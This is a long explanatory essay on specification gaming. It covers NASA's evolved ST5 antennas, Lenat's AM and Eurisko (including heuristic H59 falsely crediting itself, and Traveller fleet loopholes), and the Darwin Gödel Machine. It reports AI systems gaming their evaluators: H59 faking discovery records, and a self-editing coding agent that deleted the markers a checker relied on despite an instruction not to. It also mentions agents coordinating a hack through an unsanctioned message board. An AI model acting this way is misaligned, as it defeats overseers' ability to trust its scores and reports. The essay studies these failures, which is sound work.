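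That argument relies heavily on hindsight, though. A different rocket might have led to a different orbit and made some other property valuable, and a specification that covered every possibility would have been very hard to meet. Neither the search nor the specification seems to have been at fault, since the specification described what the mission needed before the mission changed.

### The written pattern and the desired one

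Even before the orbit changed, NASA's "desired" gain pattern put the highest gain at 90°, outside the range that the written minimum requirement covered. An antenna could have met that requirement with almost no gain at 90°, roughly where the Earth would have been.

The managers' acceptance of the helix shows that the desired pattern mattered more to them than the written minimum. Lohn and colleagues report that the managers were willing to take performance closer to the desired pattern. This meant falling slightly short of the minimum in exchange for more gain where they expected to use it.

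The managers could look at a finished design and decide that its strengths outweighed a small failure. A fitness function can make that kind of trade-off only if someone has specified how much a given strength offsets a given failure, and the formula that produced ST5-3-10 did not include this. If the helix had appeared in the program's population, the formula would have penalised it for every sampled direction below 0 dBic and given it no extra credit for reaching 4 dBic at 90°.

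The evolutionary team knew about the desired pattern when it wrote the formula, but a requirement can have no effect on a search even if everyone on the project knows about it.

### The revised search

The evolutionary team changed the program to evolve antennas with a single arm, which removed the symmetry that had guaranteed the null. The team also ruled out branches, which had proved hard to build.

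Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2005), in *Evolution, Re-evolution, and Prototype of an X-Band Antenna*, call the changes to the system minimal and say that most were in the fitness function. Hornby and colleagues likewise attribute the quick redesign to adjusting the fitness function. That may be true of the number of lines of code changed, but it understates the importance of the new layout, because a search restricted to four-armed antennas would have found nothing usable with the revised fitness function.

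The new formula again multiplied three parts together, and lower was still better:

F = VSWR part × gain part × smoothness part

The VSWR part stayed the same. The gain part had previously used one target for every angle, and now each angle had its own target, outlier limit and weight. The program worked out a penalty for each sampled direction as follows:

- If the gain reaches the target, the penalty is 0.
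- If the gain is between the outlier limit and the target, the penalty is target − gain.
- If the gain is below the outlier limit, the penalty is (target − outlier limit) + 3 × (outlier limit − gain).

The program then multiplied the penalty by the weight for that angle and added up the results. Each missing decibel costs 1 point at first, and 3 points once the gain drops below the outlier limit. Linden and colleagues give these settings:

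| Angle from the axis | Target (dBic) | Outlier limit (dBic) | Weight when receiving | Weight when transmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 35° | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 40° to 80° | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 85° and 90° | −3 | −5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

If an antenna has a gain of −1 dBic in a direction where the target is 2 and the outlier limit is 0, the penalty is 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. At 60° on the receiving frequency, the weight is 1.0, so the penalty counts in full. At 20° the weight is 0.1, so it adds only 0.5. At 70° on the transmitting frequency, where the weight is highest, it adds 20.

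The settings show how much the orbit change altered the team's priorities. NASA most wanted gain at 90° under the old plan, but the new formula gives that angle the lowest target and the smallest weight.

The weights also kept the score from matching the written requirements exactly. A gain of −6 dBic at 20° breaks NASA's new rule, but on the receiving frequency it adds only (2 + 3 × 6) × 0.1 = 2 points, while a gain of −1 dBic at 60° adds 5. The search could therefore have accepted a small violation near the zenith in return for an improvement further out. A deep null was much less likely to survive, because a gain of −30 dBic has a penalty of 92, or 9.2 points per sample even at the lowest near-zenith weight.

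The formula gave no credit for gain above 2 dBic near the zenith, and it weighted those angles far less than the band from 40° to 80°. It therefore encouraged only the adequate coverage that the zenith needed. Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antenna was designed to maximise gain towards the zenith for McMurdo, but the formula doesn't support this.

### A score for evenness

The smoothness part replaced the first formula's count of weak directions. For each angle from the axis, the program calculated the standard deviation of the gain around the antenna, then added up these values with the same weights as before.

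Linden and colleagues included it because the satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions per minute. Carlisle and colleagues put the rate at about 20, as do Webb, Carlisle and Slavin in *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission*. At either speed, every side of the antenna would face a ground station within a few seconds, and an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall with each turn.

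The spin was probably not new, since the engineers had kept the satellites largely as they were. The team more likely scored evenness now because the earlier four-arm layout had partly ensured it. Four identical arms produce a pattern that repeats every 90°, but a single crooked wire need not. When the team removed the symmetry to get rid of the null, they also removed a useful property that the first formula had not needed to include.

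Standard deviation is an imperfect measure of what the engineers wanted. An antenna with a gain of 2 dBic in every direction gets a better smoothness score than one that alternates between 2 and 6 dBic, although the second is never weaker.

Taken literally, the published formula also has a much larger loophole. It multiplies the three parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero, which is the best possible result. A plain vertical rod radiates equally all the way round, so its smoothness part would be zero and it would beat every other design, despite having a null at the zenith and the wrong polarisation. The search produced a bent wire that worked, so the program presumably contained something missing from the published description. Adding 1 to the smoothness part, as the first formula did for its gain and outlier parts, would close the loophole.

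### Four weeks to a new antenna

The team needed about three months to set up the first search and produce the initial designs. After the orbit change, they took roughly four weeks to modify the software, evolve new antennas and build prototypes. NASA Tech Briefs (2010) reports that the team built and tested two new designs and that NASA approved one for flight. Tests in Goddard's anechoic chamber confirmed that the approved design, ST5-33.142.7, met the requirements.

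The speed is a real advantage of automated search. Once engineers have built the simulator and the program, they can change the objective and rerun the search, as Lenat could with Eurisko when the rules of its war game changed. But nobody timed a conventional redesign for comparison, and the helix flew with the beam shape designed for the original orbit. Carlisle and colleagues also note that the evolved antennas had not yet been built when the orbit changed, which made them easier to revise than the helix.

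The second antenna was also less of a contest between a program and human designers than the first. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) lists as an author Bruce Blevins, who came from the New Mexico university laboratory that had designed the helix. Webb and colleagues describe the evolved antenna as the product of a partnership with that university.

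The orbit change ended ST5-3-10's chance of flying, but it gave evolved antennas a bigger part in the mission. NASA had planned to put one on one or two of the satellites as a backup and demonstration, with between a tenth and a hundredth of the main antenna's share of the signal. In the new orbit, both sides of each satellite would face ground stations equally often, so NASA put an evolved antenna on all three satellites and gave it the same share of the signal as the helix.

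On the mock-up, replacing one of two helices with an evolved antenna raised efficiency from 38% to 80%, which suggests a similar improvement on the satellites. If efficiency here means the share of power radiated, the satellites' 1.5-watt transmitter would send out about 0.6 watts with two helices and 1.2 watts with the mixed pair. Carlisle and colleagues attribute the evolved antenna's high efficiency to its lack of a matching network, which in the helix was a circuit board of extra components.

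The evolved antenna in the plotted measurements, ST5-104.33, was probably the other new prototype, not the one that flew. The 80% is well above the midpoint between the figures for two helices and two evolved antennas, about 66%, so the result seems to depend on how the antennas work together and can't be divided neatly between them.

The three satellites NASA launched in March 2006 each carried a helix facing south and an ST5-33.142.7 facing north. Carlisle and Webb report that the evolved antennas were used extensively during the three-month mission and performed very well. At the end of the mission, NASA said that both the conventional and evolved antennas had performed flawlessly. The flight therefore confirmed that the new design worked but gave no reason to rank it above the helix.

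## How Eurisko rated its ideas, and the rule that gave itself credit

Unlike the antenna search, which could bend and add wire but not alter the program that scored the results, Eurisko's heuristics could alter almost any part of Eurisko, including the records it used to rate them. Lenat designed it this way because his earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician, had started well but then stopped producing good ideas.

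### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

Lenat finished AM, his doctoral project at Stanford, in 1976. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections. They included equality, which holds when two sets have the same elements, and union, which merges two sets into one. AM also had 243 heuristics, by Lenat's later count. It had no particular result to aim for. It altered its concepts, looked for examples of the new ones, and spent more time on those that its heuristics rated interesting.

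AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used. Lenat sets out its test for whether two sets are equal:

1. If both sets are empty, return True.
2. Choose an element of the first set. If the first set is empty, return False.
3. Check that the second set contains the same element. If it doesn't, return False.
4. Remove the element from both sets.
5. Go back to step 1.

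Two sets picked at random are rarely equal, and one of AM's heuristics recommended making a looser version of any test that rarely succeeded. AM dropped step 3 and let step 4 remove any one element from each set. Given {cat, dog} and {red, blue}, the altered procedure removes one element from each, then another, finds both sets empty and returns True. Given {cat, dog} and {red}, it returns False because the second set runs out first. The altered procedure tests whether two sets are the same size, and it led AM to the concept of number.

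AM went on to addition and multiplication, and in one run it found four separate routes to multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. AM also looked at numbers with exactly three, found 4, 9, 25 and 49, and correctly conjectured that all such numbers are perfect squares. None of this was new to mathematicians, and Lenat later attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because the program's starting concepts already suited the subject so well.

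After about 200 discoveries, AM began to find fewer good concepts. Johnson reports that their share fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, as AM produced ideas like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat first suspected the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which were of little use in number theory. He added some for number theory, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

By 1983 Lenat had a further explanation. AM worked by altering pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp expresses simple mathematics so compactly that a small change to a two-line definition often produces another meaningful definition. AM built its later concepts out of earlier ones, so their definitions grew to half a page. Deleting a step from code that long is much more likely to produce nonsense.

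### Units, slots and Worth

Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976 to deal with the shortage of suitable heuristics. If AM's rules could produce new concepts, they might also produce new rules. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an If part, which tested whether the rule applied, and a Then part, which acted. Many of these parts ran to more than a page of Lisp, so altering them usually ruined them, as had happened with AM's longer definitions.

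The remedy took about six years. Lenat split the long blocks of code into short labelled pieces, which cut their average length from 60 lines to 3. For example, many rules finished by printing a message, so he gave the printing commands their own labelled place. Small changes to the pieces once again produced rules that made sense.

Lenat called each labelled place a slot, and the bundle of slots that describes one thing a unit. Eurisko had units for numbers, weapons, users and heuristics, and even for the kinds of slot. Its unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, included these entries:

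| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical object in the game | The classes it belongs to |
| InitialWorth | 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship, at first |
| Worth | 100 | The same, after simulated battles |
| MyInitialWorth | 500 | How useful the unit is to Eurisko, at first |
| MyWorth | 400 | The same, later |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons Eurisko examined, one was an energy gun |
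| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |

A slot whose name begins with "My" describes the unit as a part of Eurisko, while the other slots describe the thing the unit represents. In the unit for the energy gun, MyCreator is Lenat, because he typed the unit in, but a slot called Creator would have held the name of the person who invented the gun.

Worth is a number from 0 to 1000. The Worth of energy guns gradually fell from 500 to 100 because ships armed with them kept losing. Dozens of simulated battles had shown that a ship could afford enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and almost all ships soon carried that much. MyWorth fell because Eurisko had spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result.

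These numbers measured how well something had done but not why, and Eurisko could get the reason wrong. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range. Eurisko derived a rule from their poor record that a weapon with this limitation is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought the rule was good, but the main problem with energy guns was the armour.

The evidence for a weapon's value came from whether fleets won or lost battles. Heuristics were harder to rate because their value depended on the value of the discoveries they led to, so Eurisko needed to know which heuristic had led to which discovery. When Eurisko created a unit itself, the unit's MyCreator slot held the name of the heuristic responsible. Lenat also used his own judgement in the fleet work, rewarding the heuristics he understood and liked and removing those he considered invalid.

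### From agenda to review

Eurisko kept a separate agenda, or ranked list of tasks, for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. It chose a topic and worked on it for anything from a few minutes to, rarely, several days. Within the topic, it handled one task at a time in three stages:

1. **Select.** Eurisko rechecked the reasons for the task at the top of the agenda, since reasons go stale. If the task's rating fell below that of the next one, Eurisko moved it down the list and tried again.
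2. **Execute.** It collected the heuristics attached to the task's subject or to anything more general. For a task about energy guns, this included rules about weapons of all kinds. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a slower test of whether it really was, and then its actions.
3. **Review.** It recorded how long the task took, how much memory it used and how many rules succeeded. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might clear the way for it.

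This loop was itself a unit, so heuristics could in principle rewrite it. Lenat reports that attempts to do so always caused bugs. Having the loop on record still helped Eurisko detect faults, such as a "quick" test that took longer than the full one. This happened many times with rules that other heuristics had written.

Eurisko wrote rules in the same way as it did any other task. One general rule was to try a broader version of any operation that had succeeded many times, and a heuristic that Lenat calls H12 had done so. H12's quick test was a set of conditions joined by AND, and another heuristic changed AND to OR. If the test had been "the concept is new and has few examples", the altered version would have accepted any concept that was new or had few examples. The altered H12 passed its quick test much more often but its full test no more often than before, so the extra attempts achieved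 nothing.

Eurisko deleted the altered version and wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited changing AND to OR in any If slot, another prohibited broadening the quick relevance test, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were too broad, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

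Lenat (1982) warns in *The Nature of Heuristics* that following a bad heuristic for a while is much more serious than exploring a useless concept. A useless concept wastes the time Eurisko spends on it, but a bad heuristic can go on producing useless concepts and bad changes to other heuristics. Good heuristics were rare. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

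### Cheaper functions and a damaged environment

To let Eurisko improve its own code, Lenat gave it units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own functions. The Lisp functions included EQUAL, which tests whether two lists have the same contents, and EQ, which tests whether they are the same list in the computer's memory. Two copies of a shopping list are EQUAL but not EQ. EQ is faster because it doesn't have to read the contents.

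Eurisko gathered examples of EQ and EQUAL and correctly conjectured that any two things that pass EQ also pass EQUAL. Using one of its heuristics, it then proposed running EQ first within EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster. The speedup exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp, which programmers then fixed.

Eurisko next searched its own code for places to swap the two functions. One of its general rules was that when one function can often replace another and uses fewer resources, Eurisko should use it wherever possible. From this it derived a Lisp rule to save time by using EQ instead of EQUAL where it can. Replacing EQUAL with EQ occasionally improved the program but mostly introduced bugs. For example, if Eurisko had used EQUAL to check whether it had already tried a design, the same check with EQ would have treated every fresh copy of that design as new.

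The functions APPEND and NCONC, which both join two lists, caused similar trouble. APPEND copies the first list and adds the second to the copy, while NCONC saves time by attaching the second list directly to the first. If another part of the program still needs the original first list, that list now has extra items on the end.

Eurisko also defined the set of things that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then the set of everything else. The second set turned out to be what Lisp programmers call atoms, the indivisible items from which they build lists. Once it had this concept, Eurisko began to overwrite data that Lisp stored with its atoms, which damaged the environment it was running in. Lenat, who joked about the parallel with humanity's discovery of the atom, found the damage hard to prevent.

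The general rule had required a function that used fewer computing resources than another and could "often" replace it. Eurisko could easily record time and memory, but Lenat cared most that the program keep giving the right answers, and "often" was far too weak to ensure that. Like the tipping chair, the replacements were better on the property in the rule but failed on one that the rule barely mentioned. Eurisko eventually formed a useful concept from these mistakes, the class of functions that are fast but dangerous.

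### H59 and the protected layer

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but at first couldn't see what was so good about it. They monitored it carefully and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

Suppose a heuristic about inverse functions leads to a conjecture about primes, and the conjecture gets a Worth of 800. The inverse heuristic deserves credit, so its Worth should rise. H59 contributed nothing, but its Worth rises too because its name is on the record. H59 gets credit this way for the best discoveries of every other heuristic, so it can soon outrank all of them. Eurisko also tended to prefer rules with higher Worth, which may have given H59 more chances to run.

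In Johnson's slightly different account, H59 searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name in their MyCreator slots. It would then have credited itself with existing work, whereas in Lenat's version it added its name as each conjecture appeared. Johnson interviewed Lenat, so the two accounts are not independent evidence. Someone may eventually be able to check them against the program. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code for both programs in an archive of Stanford files in 2023, and another enthusiast has since run Eurisko.

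Johnson writes that the heuristic had, in effect, learned how to cheat, though the explanation requires no intention to deceive. Eurisko produced many new heuristics and kept those whose Worth was high. Its existing heuristics routinely looked up Worth values and wrote entries in slots, so a new one that did both was probably not very different from them. Once such a rule existed, the rating system promoted it.

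Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent. A rule to remove false names would have been a unit like any other, so heuristics could have edited or deleted it. A further rule to protect the first would have had the same weakness. He finally created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of Eurisko could not modify.

Protecting only the code that calculates Worth would not have stopped H59, which just had to write a name in a slot. The protected layer would also have had to control that slot, perhaps by recording which heuristic was running when a discovery appeared and ignoring any names that heuristics supplied. Lenat describes the layer in a single sentence, so it isn't clear how much it controlled.

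Even with accurate records, a heuristic could earn undeserved credit by making a trivial change to every promising concept, because it would be correctly listed as a contributor to each. A better test of a heuristic's value would be to switch it off and see whether discoveries slow down, a test H59 would have failed at once.

H59's success also made it easier to catch, because a Worth of 999 was high enough to attract attention. A heuristic that added its name to only one good conjecture in twenty might have passed for a moderately useful rule, and nobody would have had much reason to monitor it.

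Lenat describes a second strange bug. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that it should eliminate them. That heuristic was machine-made too, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate, which stopped the deletions. In some retellings, unlike in Lenat's account, it was the very first.

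The rule did not affect the ratings, so it was a different problem from H59. Eurisko recovered by luck. The rule would have been much more destructive if Eurisko had reached it last, or if Lenat had typed it in himself and it had therefore not applied to itself.

### Did H59 change the measure?

Evaluation tampering means raising a score by changing the evaluator or its records. The chair firm's forged score is a direct example. H59 raised its score less directly, through false information about who had discovered what. Eurisko used that information to calculate a Worth of 999 in the usual way. As far as Lenat's description goes, H59 changed neither its own Worth slot nor the method of calculating Worth. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it tampered with the inputs to the measure and not with the measure itself.

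The definition can reasonably include false inputs, even though every design supplies the evaluator with inputs. The thread chair's inputs described the chair accurately, and it got a perfect score because the simulator processed them badly. The list of discoverers was Eurisko's own record of past events, which was useful only if it was accurate, and H59 made it inaccurate. A reasonable test is therefore whether the change is to the work being evaluated or to the evaluator's record of that work.

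Eurisko's heuristics had full access, so nothing stopped H59 from writing in those slots. It was still tampering, because it defeated the record's clear purpose.

A circuit from the microchip work is harder to classify. In Lisp, AND often joins a series of checks in which the later ones make sense only if the earlier ones have succeeded. One such series confirmed that a position was on the chip's grid before examining its neighbours. Lenat explains that Eurisko had a heuristic for splitting such conditions apart and kept only the last check. Without the earlier check, the grid wrapped around, so a cell on the right-hand edge counted as a neighbour of one on the left-hand edge. This led to a remarkably small flip-flop that would work only on a Möbius strip, a loop of material with a half-twist.

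Like the thread chair, the flip-flop looked good because the computer's model of the physical world was wrong, but this time Eurisko had introduced the error itself. If the faulty check was part of the code that evaluated circuits, as seems likely, Eurisko changed its evaluator more directly than H59 did. By the definition, which covers accidents, this was tampering, even though the edit came from a general practice of splitting conditions and had nothing to do with the flip-flop's score.

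### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programs that edit themselves have become much more capable since Eurisko, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one with the same weakness. The program is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming problems instead.

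The system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent proposes an improvement to its tools or working methods, then edits its own code to make a new agent. The system tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new agents, and repeats the process. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

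These gains appear to be genuine. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on Polyglot, a second set of tasks not used in the search, and it solved 28.9% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. It also kept its lead when they swapped in a different language model. An agent that had only exploited flaws in the SWE-bench scoring would not be expected to improve in either test.

In a separate experiment, the system found a false solution. Zhang and colleagues wanted it to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a command to run a program's tests and then invented a report that they had all passed, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers around every real use of a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool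 instead of using it, and the agent lost points. The highest possible score was 2.

In 150 rounds, the system produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 legitimately, through changes that reduced invented tool use and made it easier to detect. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The model still invented tool results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

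H59 added false records and this agent stopped producing true ones, but neither changed the formula that turned the records into a score. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not modify the archive or the method of choosing which agents to develop, a restriction similar to Lenat's protected layer. This did not help, because they could edit the code that wrote the markers.

The edit looks innocent. According to a comment in the new code, it uses a structured format instead of text markers, which is a common kind of tidying. It is therefore hard to tell whether the language model was trying to defeat the checker or had ignored the instruction while reorganising the code. The agent's score would have been the same either way. The instruction makes this a worse failure than H59, because Eurisko could not understand a request to leave the discoverers' names alone, whereas a language model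 can read such a request and usually follow it.

Zhang and colleagues also hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents were editing themselves, and found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding information is an unreliable defence if agents can look for it and share it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

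For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it. Lenat built something similar. Judging by H59, such a part would also need to collect its own evidence, because the agents could still mislead it if it relied on logs they wrote.

Some researchers have instead made more of the system editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Lenat had allowed Eurisko to modify its control loop, but got only bugs. Current language models program far better than Eurisko's heuristics did, so the newer systems can benefit from this freedom. But programming skill does not prevent a system from falsifying its records, and may make it easier.

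*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that guides its search by the productivity of an agent and its descendants, together called a clade. This is sensible because an agent with a modest score may lead to excellent ones later. The method is much like Eurisko's rating of heuristics by their discoveries, and it also depends on an accurate record of what produced what, the kind of record that H59 falsified.

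## Eurisko's fleets: winning a war game through loopholes in its rules

Unlike H59, which got its high rating without discovering anything, the fleets that made Eurisko well known had to win battles, first in simulation and then against people. They won within the written rules, and several of their advantages came from oddities in those rules that the game's designers had not noticed.

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, a space fleet design contest that grew out of the role-playing game Traveller. Its publisher, Game Designers' Workshop (GDW), ran a tournament over the 4 July weekend at Origins, a national games convention. Lenat entered fleets in San Mateo, California, in 1981 and in Baltimore in 1982, and won both times over six knockout rounds. Lenat writes that nobody connected with the program had played the game, or seen anyone play it, before the first tournament.

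He also writes that the 1981 win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, which is a little generous. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a blog post on the game's history, reports three national tournaments that year, each with a different winner, and no play-off between them.

### A trillion credits to spend

Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Players designed the individual ships, trading armour against speed and fuel against weapons, and then combined them into a fleet. Ships manoeuvred little once a battle began, so the designs usually decided the result.

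The rules also set minimum standards. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum thread begun by collins355, reproduces that year's. The fleet had to be capable of "jump-3", a rating for travel between stars. Every ship had to be able to accelerate at 1 g, and ships holding at least 10% of the fleet's fuel capacity had to be able to collect fuel from gas giants.

Lenat estimated that each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each. That gives about 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, and even more possible fleets, so no computer could have checked them all.

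GDW's designers had studied the problem with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of things when costs and benefits rise in proportion to quantity. They concluded that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships. Most players brought something similar, and Lenat gave Eurisko a fleet of this kind to start from. Its 20 large ships were fairly fast and moderately armoured, and each was built around one huge gun called a spinal mount. But the rules were full of thresholds and steps, which a linear model handles badly, and this may be why the designers missed what Eurisko found.

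### Learning from simulated battles

Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game, from ships and armour to particular weapons and types of damage. The entry for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, so he was still setting up the program a month before the tournament.

He also wrote three heuristics for running simulations. They checked whether a battle was over, predicted the winner from the trend in the two sides' strength, and detected battles that would never end. If neither side's strength changed much for several rounds, Eurisko could call a draw.

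Its cycle of design and battle went roughly like this:

1. Eurisko altered a fleet, threw out any version that broke the rules, and simulated a battle between two fleets.
2. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser.
3. It wrote several general design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles.
5. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.

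Suppose the winning fleet had both thicker armour and smaller ships. Either "use more armour" or "use smaller ships" would explain the win. Eurisko could then design one fleet of large, thickly armoured ships and another of small, thinly armoured ones, and see which did better.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, lowered their ratings, and tried a very different fleet.

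Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes to simulate. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles over several weeks, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing. These figures imply an average of just under eight minutes per battle, which is plausible, though Lenat's total may include work on the 1982 fleet. Lenat left the program running overnight and removed unwanted rules each morning.

Eurisko soon began to find that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. In fleet after fleet, it sacrificed agility for more armour. It gradually replaced the huge guns with large numbers of small missile launchers.

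Eurisko also arrived at a more general rule that the right choice in almost every design decision was close to the extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Its main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and carried one of each type of small weapon, where a more obvious design would have had none or many.

Lenat doesn't explain why this worked. One likely reason is that many benefits in the game came in steps. If a ship's first laser brings a special advantage and the second adds almost nothing, the best number of lasers is one, which is nearly the minimum.

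### The fleet of 1981

GDW's magazine for Traveller players printed the winning fleet. Collins355's thread reproduces the list, and the players there have worked out what most of the ships were for:

| Class | Number | Tons each | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Main line of battle, with heavy armour and many small missile launchers |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tankers, to help meet the refuelling requirement |
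| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carrying a meson gun, which could destroy even heavily armoured ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Being too small and agile to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Unclear |

The main ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap and gave extra armour. They were small only by the game's standards, since a battleship could weigh 75,000 tons.

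The Bee had no agility and very few weapons, and players still argue about it. One player suggests in another forum thread, *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, that the Bees merely used up leftover money. Or Lenat may have left them in without knowing what they were for.

According to the same thread, the 75 main ships took over 97% of the budget. That is true at their list price of about 13 billion credits each, but at list prices the whole fleet would have cost 1.23 trillion. A player's reconstruction of the main ship in the thread also gives a price 20% below list. If that discount applied to every ship, the fleet cost about 0.98 trillion and the main ships took roughly 78% of the budget.

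### Twenty large ships against ninety-six

Lenat describes how most of Eurisko's tournament battles went:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Before the battle | 20 | 96 |
| After 1 | 15 | 81 |
| After 2 | 11 | 70 |
| After 4 | 1 | 46 |
| After 5 | 0 | about 46 |

Eurisko lost more ships than it sank in each of the first four exchanges and still won easily. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, Pete attributes this to Lanchester's law, which applies to battles where each side can aim at the other's individual units. Under this law, a side's strength is proportional to the quality of its units but to the *square* of their number, because a larger fleet has more guns firing and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

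The figures from the first exchange fit this well. The 20 large ships sank 15, or 0.75 each, while Eurisko's 96 smaller ones sank 5, or about 0.05 each. Each large ship was around 14 times as destructive as one of Eurisko's. But Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, and to offset that, each large ship had to be about 23 (4.8 squared) times as destructive.

The tournament restored every fleet to full strength after each battle, so losing 50 ships did not weaken Eurisko's fleet in the next round. Its second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. Later opponents gave up during the first or second exchange, until the final. Most of Eurisko's battles took a few minutes, compared with two to four hours for most battles in the tournament.

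So far, little of this counts as a loophole. Buying many cheap, well-protected ships instead of a few expensive ones is a reasonable way to fight. A human player had a similar idea, and his heavily armoured fleet came second.

### Spare crew and spare weapons

The simplest loophole involved the crew. When a ship took a crew hit, the rules cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Lenat says Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew but carried 101. The first hit reduced 101 to 100, which was enough to run the ship. With 99 aboard, or even 100, the same hit would have left 10.

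It isn't clear which ships used this trick. The printed list gives the main ship a crew of 131 and doesn't show a crew of 101 for any ship, though the Cisor's crew size is missing. The player's reconstruction suggests that the main ship needed more than 100 people, in which case the trick would not have protected it. Lenat may have been thinking of the 1982 fleet or simplifying an example.

The evidence for the spare weapons is better. Most of Eurisko's ships carried a single laser among about 50 batteries, or groups of weapons. Lenat writes that the laser was there to absorb damage and was not useful in combat.

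Two features of the rules made this work. In *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues, 1995), a mailing-list discussion, one player recalls that the defender chose which weapon in a category to lose after a hit. According to *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a tournament organiser's draft of possible rule changes, a ship's only battery of a given type lost strength one step at a time. Players were buying single batteries for that reason rather than to fight with them.

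Eurisko's main ship had one laser battery rated 3 and one energy-gun battery rated 4. If the rules worked as these players describe, the two could absorb seven hits before the ship lost any missiles. In the reconstruction, the two batteries cost 5 million credits on a ship worth almost 13 billion. Eurisko rated energy guns poorly because ships armed with them kept losing, but an energy gun could still be useful for absorbing hits.

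### The ship that nobody could hit

Eurisko found the most important loophole by accident. In one simulated battle, a losing fleet included a tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile ship, which Lenat calls a lifeboat. It outlasted every other ship in its fleet, and the winning fleet fired at it round after round without hitting it.

A player rolled dice to see whether a shot hit, and the target's size and agility changed the number needed. For some ships, such as a small lifeboat, the number was higher than the dice could produce, so they could not be hit. One small ship could hardly win a battle, but the rules also let a player withdraw damaged ships behind the front line and repair them. A losing player could therefore leave the lifeboat alone at the front, repair the rest of the fleet behind it, and start the battle again.

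Lenat used this in the 1981 final, against the opponent with a similar fleet. He explained that he could restart the battle whenever he was losing and let it continue once he was winning. The opponent worked through the numbers and surrendered before either side had fired.

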